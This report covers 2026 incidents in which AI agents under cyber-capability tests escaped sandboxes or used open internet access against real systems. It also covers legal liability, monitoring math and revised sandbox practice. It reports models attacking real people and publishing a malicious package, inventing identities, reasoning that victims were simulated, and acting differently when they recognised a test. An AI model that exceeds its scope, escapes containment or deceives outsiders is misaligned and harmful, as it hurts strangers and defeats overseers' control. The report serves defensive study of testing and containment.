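| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |

Mythos 5 did worst in both tests by a wide margin, which is good evidence that its behaviour wasn't just a product of one badly configured exercise. The rates are much less reliable, since Mythos 5.1's was about 100 times higher in Anthropic's test than in AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour.

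A low rate doesn't always reflect restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, their reasoning mainly cited a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. The other models more often reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Granting accounts, money or a wider connection removes some of those obstacles, so GPT-5.5's rate of zero might not hold in a test that provides them.

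Newer Claude models may have improved partly because they recognised the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while later Claude models' reasoning mentioned one much more often. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra described the results it was receiving as fabricated, so its 32% is also hard to interpret.

Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's behaviour "motivated reasoning". When they asked models whether the person under attack was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, all for the conclusion that the person was simulated. Simple confusion should also have produced some invalid arguments that the person was real. The researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's summary of its earlier work, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

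This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear statement stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement right before the model's next action, whereas the AISI researchers put theirs in a summary and then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Anthropic's scope reminders lost their effect within three turns, which would fit this explanation.

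Anthropic also identified a training decision that probably contributed. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with some tasks that couldn't be completed legitimately and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and another version without them. It released the version without them, partly because its employees found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks showed much less biased reasoning.

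The September assessment is therefore the better supported of the two. Isolation would have prevented all the incidents at Irregular, so it is the obvious fix for a tester. But deployed agents often have internet access for good reasons, and fixing a test environment does not stop a model from assuming it may use a system because it can reach it.

### What incident reports cannot show

The incident reports don't give a rate of misbehaviour that applies to other tests. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500. Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43 in AISI's test are about one in five, a rate nearly 5,000 times as high. Anthropic's total covers many exercises and models, and counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it tried. AISI's figure comes from one difficult evaluation in which later agents used accounts and messages that an earlier agent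 had left behind. Neither figure can predict how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary use.

Counts of incidents also depend on who looks and how carefully. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and most of the affected outsiders hadn't noticed anything. Another company that reports no incidents may have safer tests, or it may not have searched its transcripts.

The reports also don't show what a model believed. Anthropic now thinks it shouldn't have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Those statements changed with the audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to a follow-up question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also found weak signs of unspoken doubt in the model's internal activity, but its researchers sometimes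 disagreed about what such evidence meant.

The separate effect of internet access is also unknown. A model without a connection can't contact a stranger, so some connection was necessary for the harm. But every run in AISI's evaluation had open internet access and no cyber classifiers, and nobody repeated the runs with only one of those conditions changed. We therefore can't tell from the report whether download-only access would have kept the agents on task or led them to look for another route to the open internet. Comparing AISI's test with Irregular's doesn't help, because the exercises, models and instructions differed too. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), written while investigations were still under way, treats every claim drawn from the incidents as preliminary and does not accept companies' reports as settled evidence of cause.

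Replays can isolate some causes. Anthropic's replays show how a particular notice or reminder affected a particular model at one point in a run. But they begin partway through, and a model that has already behaved badly may be more likely to continue. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the start of the Hugging Face incident offline and varied one line of the configuration. Some agents began to coordinate on a message board shared with other agents when the line listed it, but none of 70 agents posted when the line listed a different service. This is direct evidence that a small change in what agents can reach affects what they do, though it covers only the first step of one incident.

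A similar experiment on internet access would need many more runs than AISI's. Suppose limiting Mythos 5 to downloads would halve the share of runs with an unsanctioned action, from 21% to 10.5%. A tester would need about 185 independent runs under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running them on the live internet would expose real people to the behaviour under study, so the tester would have to simulate the internet and find a way to keep the model from noticing.

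## Legal liability when a test touches the real world

If an agent under test breaks into a stranger's server, any legal responsibility falls on the people and organisations behind the test, because the model itself can't be sued or prosecuted. Convicting them would be hard under present law, because computer crime statutes depend on intent, and no tester in the 2026 incidents appears to have intended a break-in. Victims would have a better chance suing for negligence, though that claim also has problems.

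| What the agent can use | Law the tester may meet | What a case would probably depend on |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | Computer misuse statutes and negligence | Whether a person intended the unauthorised access, and whether the tester took reasonable care |
| Accounts | Contract law, through the service's terms | Whether the terms allow automated use |
| Identities | Fraud and false-document offences | Whether a person meant to deceive someone for gain |
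| Real people's records | Privacy and breach-notification law | Who decides what happens to the copied data |

### Computer misuse law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). One of its central offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information by doing so. Nearly every machine on the internet falls within the Act. Other offences cover causing damage, for example by knowingly sending code intended to damage a computer.

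Victims can also sue under the Act if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count toward that threshold, so 20 hours of work at an illustrative $250 an hour would reach it. But the victim still has to prove a violation of one of the criminal provisions, so a civil claim raises the same problem of intent as a prosecution.

Liability under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on a person's state of mind. Under section 1, a person commits an offence only if they intend to secure access and know that the access is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), doubts that OpenAI had this intent and sees a possible gap in the law where a company is only negligent or reckless. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only when the person knows that the act is unauthorised,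 so it doesn't clearly close the gap.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the US Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to break into computers. This may affect which cases prosecutors pursue, but an executive order can't change what they have to prove.

### The argument that a tester has committed a crime

A prosecutor relying on the CFAA's offence of obtaining information would need to establish four things:

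1. The agent entered an outside organisation's computer without permission.
2. In law, the tester was the person who accessed that computer.
3. The tester intended the unauthorised access.
4. The access obtained information.

The first and fourth would be easy to show for some of the 2026 incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user records.

The second is harder. The most relevant ruling is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out, then sued, and in March 2026 won a temporary order against Perplexity. The appeals court cancelled that order in August. It reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, that the assistant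 is a tool and not a person, and that on these facts the customer had accessed Amazon's computers using it. Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

This ruling gives testers limited protection because most autonomy tests have no customer between the developer and the agent. The tester sets the task and starts the run, so the tester is the nearest equivalent to Perplexity's user. If an outside evaluator runs a lab's model, the same reasoning suggests that the evaluator, rather than the lab, gains access. The court left open whether a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one gaining access, and it did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as for negligence.

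The third premise, intent, is the easiest to dispute. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, distinguishes three situations. If a person tells an agent to hack a company, the agent is that person's instrument. If the instructions are vague, a court may ask whether unauthorised access was a foreseeable result. If the agent does something nobody anticipated or authorised, criminal intent is much harder to prove.

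Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives an everyday example of vague instructions. An Australian asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

A cybersecurity test doesn't clearly match any of these situations. The tester intends a break-in at a fictional company, which isn't obviously the same as intending to attack a real one with a similar name. A prosecutor could argue wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. That argument might work against a tester who suspected the sandbox was open and chose not to check, but it wouldn't work against one who sincerely believed it was closed, however carelessly.

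Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could be reckless if it disables safeguards and runs a highly capable model connected to outside networks. They rely on a CFAA provision that applies when someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. But recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional, so the main obstacle remains.

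Both precedents are limited because the defendants deliberately took the action that led to the damage, whereas the testers in 2026 meant their agents to stay out of other people's machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers. It did more damage than he had planned, but he had designed it to enter other people's machines. In the other case, owners sued Porsche over a software update that damaged their cars. Porsche hadn't meant to cause the damage, but it had chosen to send the update.

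Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also thinks a criminal case is unlikely to succeed, according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). Calo adds that it should now be easier to prove that a similar incident was foreseeable, and Mishcon de Reya makes the same point about the next organisation in OpenAI's position. Such proof would help a prosecutor who argues recklessness and a victim who sues for negligence, although foreseeability is not the same as intent.

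All of this is lawyers' opinion about how courts might apply the statutes. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in early August 2026, no court had decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

### Internet access granted on purpose or by mistake

AISI connected its agents to the internet deliberately, while the connection at Irregular was open because of a misunderstanding. Even when a tester grants internet access deliberately, a prosecutor would have to show that the tester intended access to a system whose owner hadn't agreed to it. Granting internet access doesn't prove that intent, because testers do so for legitimate purposes such as downloading tools.

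Whether the tester opened the network connection on purpose matters more for recklessness, which generally means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. A tester who did so can't claim to have been unaware of the connection. AISI, for example, has acknowledged that it accepted the risk. A tester who believed the network was closed has a better defense against a charge of recklessness.

That answer is much less useful against a negligence claim, which doesn't require the tester to have known about the risk. A court could find that a careful tester would have checked the connection before telling a model to attack everything it could reach. A tester who deliberately opens internet access but limits it and watches the run may have taken more care than one who assumes a sandbox is closed.

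When an agent breaks out of isolation, the parties could dispute whether the developer should have foreseen it. OpenAI's sandbox had one link to the outside, a program for downloading software, and OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in that program. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have foreseen that particular flaw. A victim could reply that OpenAI was testing the models' ability to exploit flaws, so it should have expected them to try this on the sandbox.

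Cohen and colleagues advise companies that plan to reduce any safeguards to first record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the decision. They think a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. It could also be evidence against the company, because it shows that the company knew about any serious risk it describes. The analysis will help most if the precautions match the risk described.

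### Negligence and AB 316

A victim suing for negligence generally has to show that the tester owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm the law compensates. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone intended the break-in. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, a commentary by privacy lawyers, suggests negligence may fit the Hugging Face incident better than the CFAA, because OpenAI chose to disable safety filters and run the models in an environment that turned out not to contain them.

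A victim doesn't need a contract with the tester to sue. As Lawfare explains, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. After the incidents of July 2026, a tester would struggle to argue that the risk to owners of internet-connected systems was unforeseeable.

The type of harm may be a bigger obstacle, because the general duty concerns injury to people and damage to property, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. If an agent only reads files, the owner may spend a lot on investigators without suffering any physical damage. Courts differ on whether copying or altering data counts as property damage. Some victims may also have no loss to claim, since two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's tests hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

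Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and each party's share of the blame.

Suppose a victim sues a tester in California because an agent published a malicious package. Under AB 316, the tester can't avoid liability by showing that the model thought of the package itself. The tester can still argue that a careful tester wouldn't have foreseen that the model could open an account without a phone number. AB 316 makes a negligence claim easier to pursue, but the victim must still prove it. Alston & Bird note that the law doesn't alter federal criminal law.

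Axios describes a dispute over whether AI companies should instead face strict liability, which would make them pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. The case for it is that a test can harm people who had no say in it, which the economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by Mondaq, calls "a classic externality". Under a negligence rule, those people bear their own losses if the tester took reasonable care. But strict liability would make it more expensive to look for dangerous capabilities, and a developer could reduce its liability by testing less.

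### What a contract can shift

A contract between a lab and an outside evaluator can settle who isolates the network, who watches the run, who contacts any victims and who pays if something goes wrong. It can also authorise the evaluator to attack the lab's own systems, but an attack on any other system needs its owner's permission.

An evaluator's promise to cover a lab's losses doesn't take away a victim's right to sue the lab. Suppose a break-in during a test costs a company $200,000, and the evaluator has only $50,000. If a court holds the lab liable for the full amount, the lab has to pay the victim $200,000 and can recover at most $50,000 from the evaluator. Paying another company's criminal fine doesn't transfer its guilt either, and courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay the fine.

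A victim may sue both the agent's developer and the company that tested it. Experts consulted for Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* regard the developer as the most obvious target of a US civil suit. The developer probably has more money than the evaluator, but the evaluator may have made the mistake that let the agent out of the test. A clear contract won't protect either company from the victim's lawsuit, but it can prevent a dispute between them about who should have checked the connection.

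### Accounts and false identities

When an agent opens an account, it usually has to accept the service's terms. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The terms may therefore bind a tester even if none of its staff have read them. If those terms ban automated registration, the service can close the account and perhaps sue for breach of contract.

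Breaking a website's terms is less likely to be a crime. The Ninth Circuit warned against readings of the CFAA that would criminalise ordinary online activity, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ignoring a direct order to stop is more serious. In an earlier case, the same court held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA because it kept having messages sent through Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A tester who receives such a letter about an agent should assume that any permission has ended.

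False identities can raise a different problem with intent. If a model invents a person without the tester's knowledge, it is hard to show that anyone at the testing organisation meant to deceive. If the tester gives the model a false name, as ARC did in 2023, a human has planned at least part of the deception. That alone isn't fraud, because US wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and the UK's Fraud Act 2006 requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. Using an invented name on a free email account probably isn't fraud under either law, but using one to get credit might be.

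Forged documents carry more risk. US banks have to verify the identity of new customers, and UK banks have similar duties. These rules bind the bank, but a customer who deceives it can commit a separate offence. A tester who asks a model to send a forged passport to a real bank has intended the forgery, so the tester can't argue in defence that the model acted unexpectedly. Cloud companies have mostly set their own identity checks, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify foreign customers under rules similar to those for banks.

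### Copies of real people's records

Some agents in the 2026 incidents copied or read personal information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK equivalent, storing or reading a person's record counts as processing it, and most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

When an agent unexpectedly copies a database, it is debatable whether the tester is at that moment the controller of the data, because the tester didn't choose to collect it. But once the tester's staff find the records in a transcript and decide whether to keep, analyse or share them, the tester is acting as a controller and needs a lawful reason for each use. Privacy law also generally requires an organisation to delete personal data it no longer needs. These duties can conflict with the practice of publishing logs and with an investigator's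 need to preserve them.

The victim of the break-in also has legal duties. Under the GDPR, a controller must tell its regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In the United States, state laws usually require the business that owns the data to notify the people affected. A company that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't give either notice until the tester tells it about the intrusion.

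### Telling victims and governments

Laws on reporting AI incidents leave out many failures of this kind. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law and AI, 2026) examines California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, and one of those three applies only if more than 50 people are seriously injured or damage exceeds $1 billion.

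The fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face incident might not qualify. It isn't clear that the models deceived OpenAI, and the increase in catastrophic risk is even harder to show. The exception for evaluations may not apply, however, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to attack computers, not their willingness to deceive it.

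In AISI's test, the agent that invented people to vouch for its code deceived an outsider, which doesn't satisfy a condition about deceiving the developer. These laws also place the reporting duty on developers, so an independent evaluator that saw the incident first wouldn't have to report it.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report an incident if it reveals a security failure or something unexpected about dangerous capabilities, even if it harmed nobody. They would also cover models that companies use only internally. Current reports need little more than a date and a short summary, so Arnold and Llerena propose giving authorities the power to ask for details such as how the sandbox worked and how quickly the company told those affected. To limit the burden, a company could send a simple notice during an emergency and a fuller report later. They also warn that if a duty applies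 only to what a risk assessment finds, companies have a reason to assess less.

Some testers have notified authorities without waiting for a law to require it. AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it detected its agents' activity, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. OpenAI took much longer to tell Australia that an agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics.

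The Australian breach probably didn't happen in a test. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it occurred while an internal model was in training. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) refers to "internal training and evaluation", but that description covers incidents on more than one government website. The case is therefore better evidence about notification than about autonomy tests.

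Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent, which was researching medical spending, entered the portal on June 19. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing old runs. On September 10 it emailed a government address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

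A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought that email forward by at least 26 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and August 12, because the deadline starts only when the company discovers the breach. Anthropic's incidents also came to light through a search of old transcripts, so a reporting duty will miss many incidents unless companies are required to look for them.

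In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, although The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents reporting as a settled plan. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans AI legislation for 2027.

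The review also recommends looking at options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The UK already uses this kind of offence for bribery. A company is guilty if someone associated with it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI break-ins could avoid the problem of intent, because a prosecutor would need to show only that the company's AI agent had broken in. The company would then have to prove that its precautions were adequate. If a test deliberately switched safeguards off, the company's defence would depend largely on how the law defined adequate precautions for such tests.

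### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Independent testers can also face legal threats from the lab whose model they are studying. Some tests require getting around the model's safeguards, which the lab's terms may ban. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that labs promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts, provided the researchers follow rules for disclosing what they find.

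A lab's promise not to sue researchers would remove a real deterrent to independent testing, but the lab can give up only its own rights. If a protected researcher's agent breaks into a hospital's server, the promise doesn't stop the hospital from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges.

In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy against bringing CFAA charges for good-faith research into security flaws, if the work is designed to avoid harm. The policy is guidance for prosecutors, so it doesn't prevent a private lawsuit. It also fits autonomy tests poorly, because it is about people who examine a computer to make it or similar computers safer, whereas a tester whose agent gets into a hospital's server was studying the agent.

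One risk of extending the policy to AI tests is that an attacker could describe an intrusion as an AI evaluation. Mishcon de Reya warns of a similar risk when companies go beyond their own systems to defend themselves, because someone with bad intentions could pose as a well-meaning defender. A legislature could reduce this risk by protecting only testers who had registered the test beforehand and taken specified precautions. It could also limit the protection to criminal charges, so that a hospital could still recover its costs from a tester who had acted in good faith.

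## Deciding, limiting and recording what a test grants

If a tester writes down a reason and a limit for each grant before a run, other people can interpret the results, and the tester has evidence of reasonable care if something goes wrong. Most grants, such as a shell, are easy to justify because almost anyone using the model seriously would have them. Live internet access is harder to decide on because a test that includes it can harm strangers, but leaving it out can make the results misleading.

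### The argument for live access

In August 2026, after that summer's break-ins, AI and cybersecurity firms debated whether to connect their test sandboxes to the internet. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that technology firms had isolated their sandboxes for a generation to keep malware samples and unfinished apps from doing damage outside. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, was among those who thought testers might have to let some models go online under controls. He said testers have to get a model "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Irregular knows the risk unusually well because its own misconfigurations had let models onto the internet, but it also sells these tests and so has a commercial interest in the debate.

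The argument for live access in tests of dangerous capabilities has four premises:

1. The test has to put a limit on what the system could do in the world.
2. A system that did harm in the world would have live access.
3. No affordable simulation preserves what matters about the internet.
4. Testers can keep the harm from live access small.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success establishes a lower bound on a system's capabilities, but a failure doesn't establish an upper bound. A test can still set a useful statistical limit, though it applies only to the access the model had. If a model fails all 30 of 30 independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 10%. If the sandbox was sealed, that figure applies only to a model that can't look anything up.

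Many tests don't need a limit. For example, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, describes assessments that only compare a new model with an older one already judged safe. Consistent conditions matter more than realistic ones for these comparisons. Even when a limit is necessary, the tester can run a sealed version first. If the model crosses the developer's danger threshold there, connecting it to the internet would put strangers at risk only to confirm a decision the developer already has to make.

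It is largely true that a harmful system would have live internet access. Irregular argued, in a statement reported by the news site CyberScoop, that threat scenarios "lose fidelity" without some access because real attackers rely on the internet. But attackers use the internet for several purposes, such as downloading tools, reading manuals, researching a target and contacting its staff, and a tester should justify allowing each one separately. AISI opened the connection in its July test so that agents could download tools, which requires access to far less than the whole internet.

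Live access can also make a test less realistic. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software and let agents use the internet to install packages. It found agents using the connection to look at newer versions of the software, in which developers had already fixed the bugs. An attacker who needs an undiscovered flaw can't look up the answer, so a high score on that test would overstate the threat.

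Whether a simulation is good enough depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI moved from adapting public capture-the-flag exercises to building its own cyber ranges. The public exercises were too simple and rarely included defenders monitoring the network. The new ranges have a mix of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. A range can contain most of what matters for testing whether a model can break into a company's network, and local copies of tools and manuals can replace many downloads. A simulation is much weaker when the result depends on how strangers respond, or on a service that the tester didn't think to copy, like the free host in the earlier server example. The third premise is therefore fairly strong for tests of obtaining accounts or recruiting help, but weak for most tests of breaking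 in.

A comparison of access options should also account for the disruption an incident could cause. The open connection probably saved AISI some engineering work, but the incident interrupted its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. AISI stopped its related evaluations on July 28 and announced on October 1 that it could resume most of its testing.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The journalist Alspach reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts think air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks, may now be essential for the models with the strongest cyber skills. OpenAI's agents had bypassed the usual network restrictions. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security firm SentinelOne, told reporters that there may be undiscovered victims, so the known harm is a minimum.

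Even if a monitor would stop most bad actions, as supporters of controlled access can argue, that might not be enough over many runs. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If a monitor stopped 95% of such runs in time, the chance that at least one got past it in another 43 independent runs at the same rate would be 36%. If it stopped 99%, the chance would be about 9%. Restricting what the model can reach would lower the risk further, because fewer runs would depend on the monitor.

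Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, argued that companies are already testing models on the internet, "intentionally or not", and that the damage is done. This is a reason to expect more incidents, but it doesn't justify connecting any particular test to the internet.

A true air gap requires running the model inside the test environment, so a lab using an outside evaluator would have to hand over the model's weights. Most isolated tests will therefore keep at least a link to the model. OpenAI's models escaped through a single link meant for downloading software, so even a nearly sealed sandbox needs monitoring.

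Live access is therefore reasonable only when a sealed test hasn't settled the question, the answer depends on real services or people, and the tester can block a harmful action before it takes effect. If the tester can't block such actions, the test should wait, however useful its result would be.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance gives testers general principles more often than lists of what to grant. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest to law. It is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may shape what governments elsewhere expect of developers. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

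Appendix 3 of that chapter sets the standards for evaluations. According to the International Network, these include the external validity and reproducibility discussed earlier, and internal validity, which means the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test. The Future of Life Institute lists measures a developer can use to get the model's best performance, including more computing power per task, looser rate limits and further training.

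The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also asks developers to take account of software that others may foreseeably build a model into. It lets developers use a change in affordances to trigger a lighter evaluation, which doesn't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. A developer could therefore commit to a quick retest whenever it gives a model a new tool, such as a browser.

The most useful instruction for choosing grants is to match the capabilities of likely misusers. A tester still has to decide who those misusers are, and a lone fraudster and a foreign intelligence service have very different budgets. A framework from METR (2025) that draws on the Code adds safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A margin could partly compensate for access the tester withheld, but the tester would need some evidence of how large to make it.

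The International Network drew on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for three principles of test design: comparability between models, external validity and cost control. These principles can conflict, because a standard sealed sandbox helps with comparability and cost, while live access can help with external validity. The Network says the right balance depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. For agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents for more on scaffold design, sandbox configuration and reliability.

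METR's example protocol is more concrete about computing power, and recommends letting the model use computing worth at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. For a task that takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, that is at least $1,600. METR also suggests interpreting low scores very cautiously. If a model's time horizon is under an hour, METR thinks that using it, releasing it, or scaling it up by as much as four times is unlikely to create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm.

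The main protocol has no general rule for internet access, accounts or spending money. So two teams could follow it, grant different things and measure different time horizons, perhaps on opposite sides of the one-hour threshold.

AISI announced the International Network's best-practice document on July 23, 2026, two days before AISI's own agents began attacking real people. The document covers automated tests but excludes agent tests because they raise further questions, including how to configure the sandbox. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network's members discussed open problems in evaluating agents at a meeting in Seoul that month.

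Two of the document's recommendations are still useful for agent tests. It advises evaluators to grade every model's output in the same way, but to let prompts and settings differ when they want to measure each model's best performance. In an autonomy test, each model could use the scaffold that suits it, while the same script checks whether the server is running. The document also recommends that evaluators record each change they make to a test, the reason for it and its effect. For example, if a tester adds a browser after ten failed runs and the next run succeeds, readers need to know that the browser was added.

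AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with industry to develop practices that could eventually inform technical standards, but the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

### How testers changed their practice

Before the July incident, AISI had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges. It has since decided that internet access must be "actively justified rather than a default". It also promised monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI now has to design its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, so containment can't depend on the model following them.

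AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made these changes by October 1, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI describes this as the first phase and says work remains.

Anthropic has published more detail. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

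- **Network:** By default, the sandbox has no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- **Escape test:** Before the evaluation, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to get out. People supervise closely, without internet access and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.
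- **Solvable tasks:** The tester confirms beforehand that the task has a solution.
- **Scope:** Every prompt lists the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
- **Monitoring:** A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic also recommends phrasing the boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, which would make "You do not have internet access" false.

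When a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator have to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that leave the agreed scope. This condition is sensible, but it requires the evaluator to measure how well the monitor works. The evaluator could do that by instructing an agent to break the rules on a simulated network and counting how often the monitor blocks it in time.

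Anthropic built a classifier for its internal tests that can block an escape attempt before the action runs. The company also searched transcripts from recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none compromised systems outside the sandbox. Such mistakes seem common enough to justify checking the sandbox before every evaluation, even if it worked properly last time.

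OpenAI's plans were less specific. On August 4, it announced a review of how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and of its expectations for credentials, monitoring and stopping a run. Claims Journal reports that the company also aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes when its most capable unreleased models behave worryingly.

An agent can take many actions in thirty minutes. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in the run that ended with a malicious package on PyPI. If that run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, the range Anthropic gave for these incidents, the model took roughly 30 to 90 actions every half hour. An alert on a thirty-minute schedule would help with the investigation, but preventing harm requires software that can block an action immediately.

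These changes will also affect published scores. If a new model does worse on a restricted cyber range than its predecessor did with open internet access, the restriction may be the reason. A tester can check by rerunning the older model under the new conditions, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers require when they change an environment.

### Three rules for a regulator

A regulator who wants to classify systems by their autonomy has to specify what access the test grants, and there are three obvious rules for doing so. Suppose a company sells an agent that answers customers' emails, and the regulator applies stricter requirements to any system that completes more than half of a set of day-long computer tasks. The scores below are invented for illustration.

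| Rule | What the tester grants | Score | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant what the product will ship with | Email only | 4% | Missing what buyers can easily add |
| Grant what a user could readily attach | Email, a shell, a browser and a user's ordinary accounts | 65% | Calling a product autonomous because of tools that few buyers use, or work that the tester did |
| Grant a fixed standard set | A shell, simulated websites and $50 | 40% | Either error, depending on how the set compares with real use |

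The stricter rules would apply to the product only if the regulator chose the second approach, even though the model is the same in every row.

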